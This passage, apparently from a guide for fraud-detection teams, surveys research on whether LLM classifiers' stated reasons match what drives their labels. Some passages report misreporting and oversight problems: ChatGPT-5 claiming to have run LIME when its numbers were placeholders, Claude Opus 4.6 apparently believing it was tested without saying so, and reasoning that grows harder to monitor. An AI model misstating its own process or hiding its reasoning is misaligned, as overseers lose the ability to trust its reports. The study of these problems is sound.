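Fine-tuning may also matter because it taught the models to label texts but not to explain their labels, so their selections may no longer have matched what they had learned to use. Llama 3's results on medical professions fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, it already identified 83% of the professions correctly, and masking its own selections changed 37% of its labels, compared with 29% for gradient×input. After fine-tuning, the figures were 16% and 19%. For the other two models, however, masking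 the attribution selections changed more labels on this task even before fine-tuning.

A fraud team should test both kinds of selection on the model it uses. The test should mask the same number of words for each method, include wrong labels, and compare the results with those from masking random words. It should also mask the whole record once, because if the label doesn't change even then, the test can't show whether any reason is faithful.

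### Comparing what drives the label and the reason

Another approach measures which words in the record influenced the model as it wrote its reason, without altering the reason itself. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) introduced CC-SHAP, a score that compares these influences with those on the label.

The calculation starts with a Shapley value for each word's effect on the label. Dividing by the total size of all the effects, ignoring plus and minus signs, turns the values into shares:

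aⱼ = φⱼ ÷ Σ|φᵢ|

The same calculation for every token of the reason, averaged over the whole reason, gives a second set of shares, bⱼ. CC-SHAP is the cosine similarity between the two sets:

CC-SHAP = Σ aⱼbⱼ ÷ (√Σaⱼ² × √Σbⱼ²)

A CC-SHAP score of 1 means the words have the same relative influence on the label and the reason, and −1 means their influences are exactly opposite. In the cleaner ad, housing accounts for about 59% of the influence on the label, Marta for 34% and cash for 8%. Suppose the model writes a reason about pay and accommodation, and cash accounts for 70% of the influence on its wording, housing for 30% and Marta for none. The score is then 0.44.

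CC-SHAP needs no matching step, but it doesn't check the content of the reason. If "Marta" influenced both the label and the sentence "The contact gives only a first name", the score would be high even though the sentence misstates the cause. Parcalabescu and Frank describe the method as a measure of self-consistency, not of faithfulness.

The study tested 11 open models on five tasks. On the three tasks in its main results, scores for reasons written after the answer ranged from −0.19 to 0.25. Models trained to follow instructions usually scored higher than the versions without that training, but larger models did not consistently score higher than smaller ones. Each example took about four minutes to compute.

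### Forty emails

Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025) adapted CC-SHAP for phishing detection in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*. They tested three models on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

| Model | CC-SHAP, phishing emails | CC-SHAP, legitimate emails | Phishing emails caught | Legitimate emails passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
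| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 0.97 | 30% | 100% |
| Wizard 7B | 0.12 | 0.19 | 80% | 95% |

The Llama models scored above 0.95 for consistency on CC-SHAP but missed most of the phishing emails, while Wizard scored only 0.12 and caught 16 of the 20. A bank that chose its detector by CC-SHAP alone would therefore have picked a poor one.

The high scores may not reflect good reasons either. Llama 3 called 34 of the 40 emails legitimate, which suggests their content often had little effect on its label. CC-SHAP converts effects into shares, so it can make tiny differences look as important as large ones. It also gives a perfect score if every word has the same small positive effect on both the label and the reason, even though such a reason wouldn't single out anything in the email. Kuikel and colleagues don't report enough detail to tell whether this happened.

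Another reason for doubt is that Parcalabescu and Frank got scores between −0.11 and −0.04 on their three main tasks with the same version of Llama 2 7B. Emails differ from logic questions, but a jump from those scores to 0.97 suggests that the two versions of CC-SHAP may not be comparable.

Kuikel and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on thousands of emails, which raised the Llama models' accuracy to between 91% and 93%, above Wizard's 84%. The CC-SHAP scores are for the models before fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the reasons became more or less consistent as detection improved.

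### Stated effects in financial decisions

Shapley values are easier to use with financial data, because each field already has a name and there are far fewer fields than words in an email. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025) took four models of 3 to 9 billion parameters and compared their statements about such fields with the fields' effects on their predictions. The tasks were to predict company bankruptcy, loan repayment and the expiry of financial licences, and none involved fraud.

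The researchers calculated Shapley values for 250 records per task. They classed a field's effect as positive if higher values tended to raise the predicted probability, and as negative if higher values tended to lower it. Fields with a correlation between −0.1 and 0.1 were classed as neutral. They then gave the model each field's name and asked whether the field's impact would be positive, neutral or negative.

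| Model | Agreement, answer only | Agreement, answer with a short explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 50% | 57% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 46% | 47% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25% | 29% |

Random guessing would give 33%. The figures are averages over the three tasks, which have only 47 fields in total, so the results for Qwen and Mistral are compatible with guessing. Gemma did better than chance but was wrong about more than 40% of the fields. Some errors were about the fields with the most influence.

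AlMarri and colleagues suspect that the models judged fields by their names. For example, "profit" sounds good for a company, regardless of how a model uses the number. Replacing the names with neutral codes and asking the same questions again could test this.

AlMarri, Marti and colleagues' *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) found a mismatch in a related task. Three models all wrote that a high level of debt relative to income makes a borrower less likely to repay, but Shapley values showed that Gemma 2 9B tended to raise its estimate of repayment when this ratio was high. An applicant who received Gemma's explanation would reasonably conclude that paying off debt would help, but doing so might have lowered the model's estimate.

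In both studies, however, the models answered general questions about a field without seeing a particular company or borrower. "Debt makes repayment less likely" is a sensible statement about lending, and the prompts didn't explicitly ask the models to describe their own behaviour. The figures therefore show that general statements are a poor guide to how these models predict, but they don't show how often a reason for a single decision is wrong. A bank could measure that by showing the model one transaction, asking what affected the label, and comparing the answer with the Shapley values for that transaction.

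### Do newer models do better?

Most of the models in these studies are small, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, and some date from 2023. Their failures may not carry over to the much stronger models now available. Researchers keep using small models partly because measuring influence takes many runs. AlMarri and colleagues needed about 440 runs for a loan application with 21 fields. Commercial models also often don't provide the probabilities that such calculations need. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* concludes that existing faithfulness measures do not scale to the most advanced models.

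In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had to decide whether two records described the same thing, such as a product listed on two websites, and score how much each field or word had contributed to its decision. The researchers then removed the highest-scoring fields or words in stages and measured how quickly performance fell. They summarized the result as the area under the performance curve, where a lower figure means that the scores identified the important fields or words better.

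The models' own scores gave areas from 0.13 to 0.32, while methods that repeatedly changed the records and tracked how the answers changed stayed below 0.10. ChatGPT-5 did best of the three models. The comparison somewhat favours the methods that change records, because they find important items in much the same way as the test checks them. It also covers only numerical scores, and free-text reasons might do better or worse.

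The researchers then asked the models how they had calculated their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, an established attribution method that tests many altered copies of a record, and gave the formula. It had not run LIME, and in several replies it admitted that the numbers were only "illustrative placeholders". Claude claimed only to have compared the fields and judged which differences mattered. A model's account of how it produced an explanation therefore needs checking as much as the explanation itself.

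The models' scores were still a useful starting point. Teofili and colleagues used them to shortlist items and tested mainly those, widening the list when the scores on it were too low. This was nearly as faithful as the full methods and used between a tenth and a hundredth of the tokens. A fraud team could similarly start by testing the details that a reason cites, but it would also need to test some that the reason leaves out to find omissions like the name Marta.

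Larger open models have had mixed results too. In *From Scoring to Explanations*, Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026) asked models with up to 235 billion parameters to rate teachers' feedback in classroom transcripts and pick the ten most influential sentences. Removing those sentences generally changed the LLMs' ratings less than removing sentences chosen by SHAP changed the ratings of smaller, fine-tuned models. They applied SHAP only to the smaller models, so the difference may partly reflect how sensitive each model was to missing sentences. A transcript can contain many examples of good feedback, so a model might give the same rating without the ten sentences it picked.

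## Predicting labels from reasons, and testing on models with known rules

If a reason identifies what a classifier responds to, reading it should help someone guess how the classifier will label similar records. Suppose a model labels the cleaner ad RISKY and writes that housing can make a worker dependent on the employer. A reader who sees the ad without the housing line would guess SAFE, which is correct in the running example. A reader who had seen only the sentence about cash would wrongly guess RISKY.

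This property is called simulatability. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to match sentences to words, which attribution requires. It also doesn't require the model's probabilities, so it can be done on commercial models too.

### The normalized gain

Good guesses don't prove that a reason is informative, because a reader may guess just as well without it. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, by Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues, deals with this by having a second language model, the predictor, guess twice. The predictor sees one record, the label that the tested model gave it, and a similar record whose label it has to guess. It then guesses again with the tested model's reason added. The score is

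normalized gain = (accuracy with the reason − accuracy without it) ÷ (1 − accuracy without it).

If a predictor gets 70% of labels right without reasons and 79% with them, the gain is (0.79 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 0.30, meaning the reasons reduced the predictor's errors by 30%. A gain of 0 means the reasons didn't help, and a negative gain means the predictor did better without them.

Dividing by the gap makes easy and hard datasets comparable, but makes the gain unstable when labels are easy to guess. If a classifier labels 97% of a job board's ads SAFE, always guessing SAFE is 97% accurate. The gap is then only 3 points, so one more correct guess per 100 ads would add 0.33 to the gain. A fraud team would therefore need a test set with plenty of both labels. Mayne and colleagues chose their similar records to include both outcomes.

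### What the reasons of 18 models added

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including the leading models of late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of records. Six of their seven datasets cover heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer recurrence, employees leaving their jobs, income, and responses to a bank's marketing. The seventh consists of moral dilemmas about a car and pedestrians. None involves fraud or trafficking, although a row of customer data resembles a row of transaction data.

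Outside the dilemmas, both records in a pair came from the same existing dataset and differed in at most two fields, so the researchers didn't have to write artificial edits. Five models made the predictions, and four of them were also among the 18 tested. These are the averages for some of the tested models:

| Tested model | Accuracy without reasons | Accuracy with reasons | Normalized gain | Reasons after which all five predictors were wrong |
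|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 35% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 35% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28% | 7.8% |

All 18 models had gains, ranging from 11% to 37%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, had the highest. Gains rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models.

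The gain depended more on the subject than on the model. It averaged 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where Gemma 3 12B's gain was −30%, meaning that its reasons made predictors considerably worse at guessing what it would do. A good score on medical records is therefore weak evidence that a model's reasons for flagging job ads are faithful, since those judgements may also involve gender and social status.

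The gain also depends on the predictor. Reasons raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65% to 77%, but Gemini 3 Flash's only from 79% to 84%, because Gemini was already more accurate without them. Similarly, a moderator who has worked with a classifier for a year might learn less from its reasons than a new colleague would.

Mayne and colleagues also compared the reasons that Qwen 3 models wrote for users with the models' full reasoning traces. The reasons helped predictors more, even though the traces were about five times as long. A trace may contain more of what influenced the label, but a reader has to pick it out from the rest of the text.

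### How much of the gain is self-knowledge?

A reason could help a predictor just because it is sensible. If most models rely on chest pain when they assess heart disease, an explanation that mentions chest pain will help predict any model's answer. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each reason with one that a model from a different family had written for the same record and answer.

In all five families, the models' own reasons improved predictions of their labels more than other models' reasons did, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own reasons and 31.7% with other models' reasons. The advantage held even when the other models were stronger. This is hard to explain unless a model has some information about its own decisions that an outsider lacks. Some of that information may come from its reasoning trace, but the Gemma 3 models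 also had an advantage, and they don't write one.

In the same figures, roughly nine-tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the reason. That model couldn't have been reporting how the first one reached its answer, so most of the gain seems to come from considerations that capable models share. This is reassuring for a classifier that judges records much as other models do, but much less so for one that relies on the name Marta, since nobody would guess that from common sense.

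Some of the gain may also come from reducing the predictors' bias towards predicting that a changed record would get a different label. Without reasons, they predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where the label stayed the same, and reasons lowered this to between 12% and 20%. Mayne and colleagues count this as a benefit, since the reasons corrected real errors. But a reason might reduce these errors merely by making the original label sound well supported, without identifying what caused it.

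### What a positive gain leaves open about one ad

An average gain can hide many bad reasons. Suppose a predictor guesses the labels of 100 ads and improves from 70 correct to 79 after seeing the reasons. The reasons may have corrected nine guesses and spoiled none, or corrected 20 and spoiled 11. The gain is 0.30 either way, but a moderator should trust the reasons much less in the second case, so an evaluation should report both counts.

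A reason can also help a reader predict the label correctly after one change to an ad but not after another. In the cleaner ad, a reader who relies on the sentence about housing predicts the correct label for the version without housing, but the wrong label for the version that says "Call Susan", because nothing in the sentence suggests that the name matters. This omission doesn't lower the score if the test contains no pairs with different names.

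Real records are also harder to test with because their details tend to occur together. If most ads that offer cash also offer housing, a reason that cites only cash will often help predict the label even when housing is the actual cause. Changing one detail at a time separates the two. Mayne and colleagues object that such edits miss combinations of details and can create records that make no medical sense. Both criticisms are fair, and a fraud team could use pairs of real records to measure how useful reasons are overall and single edits to investigate the details it is worried about.

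Mayne and colleagues call a reason highly misleading if all five predictors guess wrong after reading it. Between 6% and 15% of the reasons met this definition. That range probably overstates how often the reasons misled the predictors, since it includes cases where the predictors would have guessed wrong without them. Still, the shared errors suggest that several reviewers checking the same reason could all draw the same false conclusion.

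In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures when the numbers are equal. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, but it would have predicted going straight both times. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same thing.

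Highly misleading reasons were not generally associated with protected characteristics. In the income data, they were no more common when a person's sex, race or age was changed, but they were more common when education was changed. In the breast cancer data, they were most strongly associated with radiation therapy. Some relevant considerations may be hard for models to put into words. These results don't rule out hidden bias in a trafficking classifier, because this kind of test can reveal bias only if the classifier responds to the protected characteristic.

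The models' inconsistent answers were not the main cause of wrong guesses. Mayne and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B repeatedly to find its most common answer to each question. A predictor that always guessed that answer would have had a gain of 78%, compared with the 36% that predictors achieved using the model's reasons.

### Do such tests measure faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that existing tests check whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether its explanations are faithful. They write that faithfulness concerns the process inside the model that produced the outputs, and that consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

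Suppose one program labels job ads and another writes the reasons. The second program can predict which details affect the first one's labels, and it always mentions them. Its reasons would pass every test that edits an ad and compares the new label with the reason, even though it played no part in the decision. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that something similar could happen within a single LLM, since the parts that produce the answer might not overlap with the parts that produce the explanation. A model could also deliberately hide its real behaviour by producing consistent outputs.

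Eight existing tests gave widely different results on the same 11 models. On a sentence-logic task, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, scored 100% on two tests and 0% on three others. Its answers hardly ever changed when researchers altered the input or the reasoning, which raises its score on some tests and lowers it on others.

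The tests can disagree in this way without all being wrong, because they measure different things. Some check whether the answer depends on reasoning that the model wrote beforehand. Others, such as the insertion test, check whether a reason mentions a word that changed the label. But because their results differ, "the model's reasons are 65% faithful" has no clear meaning unless the writer names the test.

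Mayne and colleagues instead define an explanation as faithful to the extent that it lets someone else predict the model's answers in similar cases. By that standard, the imaginary pair of programs gives faithful reasons. A moderator who wants to know which ads will be flagged, and what would change the label, might well agree. A developer would have more cause to worry, because two separate processes that agree on every tested ad may disagree on a new kind of ad, and nothing in the reasons would indicate this beforehand.

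The objection also weakens the evidence from a pass more than the evidence from a failure. If changing the name Marta to Susan repeatedly changes the label and the reasons never mention the name, the reasons leave out a cause, however the model works inside. If the reasons do mention the name, they may still come from a process separate from the one that produced the label. A fraud team can therefore reject a classifier's reasons after a failure with more confidence than it can approve them after a pass.

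### The case against editing records

Herrewijnen and colleagues make a more practical argument in their 2026 position paper. They argue that three assumptions behind faithfulness tests, identified earlier by Jacovi and Goldberg, all fail for LLMs. They mainly criticize tests that change the input and compare the outputs. The last column of the table below gives precautions that at least partly address each criticism.

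| Assumption | Problem with LLMs | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way | Even one model can give different labels and reasons for the same record | Run every version many times |
| A model treats similar records similarly only if its reasoning is similar | Removing a comma can change the label | Measure the effect of harmless rewording first |
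| Some parts of a record matter more than others, and each has an independent effect | The model may rely on what it learned in training, and unnatural edits can cause odd behaviour | Use real records and test combinations of details |

Researchers already take some of these precautions, such as the repeated runs in *Walk the Talk?* and the real records that Mayne and colleagues used. The precautions take time and money, and they can't guarantee that an edit changes only what the researcher intended.

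The complaint about knowledge from training partly supports the tests. Suppose a model cites housing as the reason for its label, and someone deletes the line about housing. If the label stays the same because the model associates all cleaning jobs with exploitation, the test has correctly shown that the reason was incomplete or wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge that an unchanged label can be evidence of unfaithfulness.

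They don't discuss simulatability, so their criticisms don't straightforwardly apply to the normalized gain. They would like researchers to ask whether explanations help people make decisions, but they don't want to abandon faithfulness, and they write that an unfaithful explanation "cannot be safely acted upon". That position requires a way to identify unfaithful explanations.

Mayne and colleagues raise another problem with tests that plant misleading hints. As models improve, they fall for fewer hints, which leaves fewer chances to see whether they admit using one. Anthropic wrote in the documentation for its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, that it had no viable dedicated evaluations for the faithfulness of reasoning.

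### Training a model to follow a known rule

Many of these arguments persist because nobody knows the true reason for a classifier's label. Researchers can avoid this problem by training a model to follow a rule they chose, so that they know what a correct explanation should contain.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a condo. Every option had five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and +100. The character preferred the option with the higher total:

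total = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅,

where each x is the option's value for one attribute, on a common scale, and each w is the weight.

The models were trained on 50 choices by each character, 5,000 in all, but the training data didn't include the weights. Plunkett and colleagues then had the models make 5,000 new choices and estimated the weights behind them. These correlated with the intended weights at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o mini, where 1 is a perfect match, so the training had worked well, though not perfectly.

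Next, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute. They did this in separate conversations so the model couldn't infer the weights from its earlier choices. The table shows how closely the reported weights matched those implied by the trained model's choices.

| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, without the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
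| Model trained on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Model also trained to report weights correctly | 0.74 | 0.75 |

This is convincing because the weights were random. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, so a model couldn't give the right answer by describing what people usually want. The weights reported by the original models were almost unrelated to the trained models' choices. For a fraud classifier, the equivalent would be a rule that gives many points for a contact called Marta and none for cash. A model that reported this rule would be describing what it had learned instead of repeating common beliefs about trafficking.

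A correlation of 0.54 means that the reports accounted for only about 29% of the variation in the weights (0.54 squared). The further training raised this to about 55%, even on characters whose weights the model hadn't practised reporting. The best result Plunkett and colleagues know of for people in similar experiments is a correlation of about 0.80, or 64% of the variation.

The researchers also tested preferences the models already had, such as which cereal a model thought Jean Valjean would like. Practice in reporting weights raised the correlation for these preferences from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This suggests that the benefit isn't limited to preferences the researchers had instilled. It is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, though, because a model could use the same common-sense picture of Valjean to choose his cereal and to describe his tastes.

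### From reported weights to written reasons

Plunkett and colleagues asked their models directly for numbers, whereas a fraud classifier writes a few sentences of reasons alongside a label. The researchers also asked about every attribute and discarded answers that left one out or invented one, so omissions and invented details, two of the ways a classifier's reason can fail, couldn't affect the result. A model may be able to state the weight it gives to a contact's name when asked, but never mention the name otherwise.

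The researchers don't claim that the models found the weights by introspection. Training a model to choose in a certain way may also have taught it to describe itself that way. For a moderator, this matters only if the model's description can stop matching its choices, which might happen if later training changed how it labels ads but not how it describes itself.

A fraud team could build a similar test by training a copy of its classifier on ads labelled by an invented rule. The rule should include at least one detail that no expert would expect, so that a reason based on common knowledge would fail the test. The team should also check which rule the copy actually learned, as Plunkett and colleagues did, because a reason that states the intended rule is wrong if the copy learned a different one. Even then, the result would apply only to the copy, since the classifier in daily use learned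 from real ads and its rule may be too complicated to state in two sentences.

### Testing the tests

If researchers know which of two reasons is correct, they can also check whether a faithfulness test rates it higher. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) introduced a score for this called diagnosticity, which is the probability that a test rates the more faithful of two explanations higher. A test that picked at random would score 0.50.

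*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) adapted the score to written reasons. It used two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one version receives the false claim that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. The reason "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second, although it is as fluent as "Rihanna is a lawyer" and supports the same answer.

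In their main experiment, Zaman and Srivastava put the new facts in the prompt rather than training the models on a rule, as Plunkett and colleagues did. They applied seven tests to two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies, counting objects and answering multi-step questions. This gave eight scores for each test, except CC-SHAP, which had two sets of eight because it works with reasons given before or after the answer.

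| Test | What it does | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the reasoning | 0.509 | 0.609 |
| Adding mistakes | Puts an error in the reasoning | 0.405 | 0.599 |
| Early answering | Cuts the reasoning short | 0.286 | 0.752 |
| Filler tokens | Replaces the reasoning with dots | 0.266 | 0.824 |
| CC-SHAP, reason after the answer | Compares influences on the answer and the reason | 0.345 | 0.898 |
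| CC-SHAP, reason before the answer | As above | 0.318 | 0.939 |
| Simulatability | Checks whether the reason helps to predict the answer | 0.005 | 0.077 |
| Insertion test | Adds a word and looks for it in the reason | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Zaman and Srivastava conclude that all the tests often fail to beat chance. They write that none exceeded 0.50 on every model and task, but in their table paraphrasing exceeded it in all eight cases, five of them significantly. Even at its best score, 0.609, it would still have ranked the wrong reason higher, or the two equally, in about four out of ten pairs. The results are discouraging for anyone who wants to use such a test to decide whether to trust a single reason.

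### Why two tests scored almost zero

The scores for simulatability and the insertion test are very low mostly because Zaman and Srivastava count a tie, where both reasons get the same mark, as a failure. Suppose a test scores the faithful reason higher in 2 pairs out of 100, scores the unfaithful one higher in 1, and ties on the other 97. Its score is 0.02. If each tie counted as half a success, as expected from a coin toss, the score would be 0.505. The test is uninformative, but it ranks the unfaithful reason higher in only 1% of pairs, not 98%.

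Changing how the other tests are scored supports this reading. On fact-checking with Qwen, the filler-token test scored 0.008 when it recorded only whether the answer changed, and 0.824 when it measured how far the answer's probability moved. The finer measure rarely produces a tie, so the test has many more chances to be right. A fraud team should likewise record how much the probability of RISKY moves, where the model makes it available.

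The design also made ties likely. The researchers wrote both reasons in advance to fit the edited facts, so neither would normally contain a randomly inserted word. Their version of simulatability measures whether a reason helps someone predict the answer to the same question. "Rihanna is a researcher" and "Rihanna is a lawyer" both lead to the answer no, so they help equally.

The normalized gain is based on predictions about a different record, so it could distinguish between the two reasons. On the question "Is Rihanna a lawyer?", the two reasons predict opposite answers, and only one prediction is right for each version of the model. Zaman and Srivastava's result is therefore not evidence against Mayne and colleagues' method, which nobody appears to have tested in the same way.

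The models also may not always have used the edited facts. If an edit worked, the model should assign the matching reason a higher probability than the other one. It nearly always did for fact-checking, but less than half the time for analogies. The highest CC-SHAP scores, 0.898 and 0.939, come from analogies, where the supposedly faithful reason may not have been faithful. The fact-checking results deserve the most weight, and CC-SHAP scored between 0.540 and 0.598 on them.

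A trafficking team could run the same kind of check with two versions of its classifier, one trained to react to housing and the other to a contact's name. The team would collect ads that both versions label RISKY, give each test a reason about the housing and a reason about the name, and see which reason scores higher for each version. A test whose results didn't distinguish the two versions would be no use for finding the problem in the cleaner ad.

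### Reading the model's internal activity

Parcalabescu and Frank suggest that future work look inside the model. Researchers have begun to translate activations, the numbers that pass between a model's layers, into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a tool from Anthropic that works in two steps:

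1. One model reads the activations and writes a description of them.
2. Another model reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the original activations.

The two models train together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. Leaving important information out of the description makes the reconstruction worse, so the first model learns to include it. No person has to label what the activations mean.

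Anthropic used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model appeared to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with other methods. A fraud team might hope to find a similar discrepancy, such as a description that mentions the contact's nationality when the written reason cites only the pay.

But finding a detail in the activations doesn't show that it affected the label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their tool can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation, which a model may have inferred from the text without using them. If a description of the cleaner ad included that Marta is probably a woman from abroad, the team would still need to change the name and see whether the label changed. The tool is better for finding details to test than for replacing the test.

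The descriptions are also written by a language model, so they may be unfaithful too. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't explicitly reward faithful or understandable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training, but a description could still contain something that isn't in the activations.

Other tools pick out single concepts instead of writing sentences. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report, as a preliminary result, a method that more reliably finds the intermediate concepts a model uses to reach an answer.

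Inspecting a model's activations may become more important as models write down less of their thinking. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey is concerned that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will therefore catch fewer problems, and argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

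Even a complete account of a model's internal activity might not settle the dispute over faithfulness because, as Parcalabescu and Frank note, it is unclear how much the processes behind an answer and its explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. Most fraud teams will first meet a simpler obstacle, which is getting access to the model's activations. A bank that uses a commercial model through its developer's interface generally can't see them. A team that runs a popular open model itself could try the tool from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who released trained versions for such models.

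## Designs and training that tie the reason to the decision

The tests above examine a reason after the model has written it. A developer can also build the classifier so that part of the reason has to be true, or try to make the model write more faithful reasons.

### A checklist that sets the label

In a checklist design, the model never chooses between RISKY and SAFE. It answers one narrow question per indicator, with a quotation from the ad, and ordinary code counts the answers and sets the label. Zhou and colleagues' few-shot prompt also has a two-sign rule, but there the model does its own counting. With their four warning signs, the cleaner ad might produce these answers:

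| Indicator | Answer | Quotation |
|---|---|---|
| No named employer, and contact only by phone or message | Yes (1) | "Call Marta, 555-0142" |
| Unclear pay | Yes (1) | "Cash paid weekly" |
| Vague duties | No (0) | "Cleaner wanted" |
| Odd screening or unrealistic claims | No (0) | None |

The code then applies the rule

label = RISKY if a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₄ ≥ 2, otherwise SAFE,

where each a is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The total is 2, so the label is RISKY. The system can tell the moderator that it flagged the ad for naming no employer and not stating the pay, and this is exactly why the code chose RISKY. The rule also shows what would change the label. If the ad stated an hourly wage and the other answers stayed the same, the total would fall to 1 and the label would be SAFE.

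This guarantee covers only the step from the answers to the label. An LLM still writes the answers, and "Cash paid weekly" is borderline because it gives a schedule but no amount. Suppose the model answers yes to "unclear pay" in 80% of runs when the contact is named Marta and in 30% when she is named Susan, and its other answers never change. The ad is then labeled RISKY at the same rates. The name affects the label through the answer about pay, but the printed reason never mentions the name.

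A checklist makes it easier to find a name's influence on the decision. When a tester swaps the names in a case, an ordinary classifier shows only that the label changed. With a checklist, the tester can see that the name changed the answer about pay, which it shouldn't affect. The checklist has no question about housing, so housing can affect the label only by distorting another answer. An agency that considers housing relevant has to add a question about it.

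The answers are more trustworthy if the developer asks each question in a separate call and keeps the two-sign rule out of the prompt, so that the model can't adjust one answer to reach a particular total. A quotation can't prove that information is missing. If the indicator is that an ad names no employer, it is better to ask the model to quote the employer's name and have the code count the indicator when the reply is empty. A reviewer then has to check only whether the model overlooked a name.

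A classifier can give a faithful reason for a wrong decision if the rule it follows is badly worded. Hakim and colleagues' phishing detector includes fixed rules about the technical records that legitimate mail senders publish. In a test on 180 legitimate and 140 phishing emails, a literal version of these rules wrongly flagged 37 legitimate ones. A version that followed the email standards more closely wrongly flagged 13 and still caught all 140 phishing emails. The 24 additional false alarms under the literal rules would still have come with faithful reasons.

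A simple count can also be inaccurate. Siraj and colleagues found that ranking by the number of warning words barely beat a random order. Giving each indicator its own weight may improve accuracy without losing the guarantee, because the code still calculates exactly how many points each answer contributes.

Researchers have tried related ideas on other tasks. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) describes one method that splits a problem into smaller questions. In another, FLARE, the model writes the problem as a logic program and simulates running it. Comparing the simulation with a real run can expose steps that the model invented.

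### Choosing passages before classifying

Another way to limit what can influence a label is to split the work into two steps. A selector reads the whole ad and picks out passages, and a separate classifier labels the ad from those passages alone.

If the selector passes on only "Housing provided" and the classifier outputs RISKY, the classifier can't have used the contact's name, which it never received. By construction, the selected words are sufficient to produce the label. But the selector did receive the name. Suppose it picks "Housing provided" when the contact is Marta and "Cash paid weekly" when it is Susan, and the classifier labels only the housing passage RISKY. The name then determines the label through the choice of passage, while the moderator sees only a sensible quotation about housing.

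A tester can look for this by changing details outside the selected passages and checking whether the selection changes. The test takes little compute because it doesn't involve the classifier.

Selection can also remove needed context. A selector that shortens "No housing provided" to "housing provided" reverses the meaning. Passing whole sentences to the classifier prevents this, but no passage can show that the ad fails to name an employer. If the classifier adds a sentence of its own, such as "The employer provides housing so that the worker cannot leave", that sentence can claim more than the ad supports as easily as it could without selection.

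Some indirect evidence suggests that it helps to have a model quote passages and then decide from them alone. In Tapwal and colleagues' study, irrelevant tags swayed LLM judges much less when the judges had to write notes with quotations and then rank the texts using only those notes. A fraud system could enforce this restriction by making the decision in a separate call that receives only the quoted passages, because a model that sees the full text may not follow a prompt telling it to use only those passages.

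### Letting another system set the verdict

A developer can also have another system make the decision and store the evidence for it. The language model then only describes that evidence, so a poor description cannot change the decision.

Hakim and colleagues' CyberCane works this way. To score an email, it finds the three most similar known phishing emails. If s is the highest similarity and m is the average of the three, the combined similarity is

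n = 0.65s + 0.35m.

The detector then calculates a risk score,

r = the larger of n and 0.7n + 0.3p,

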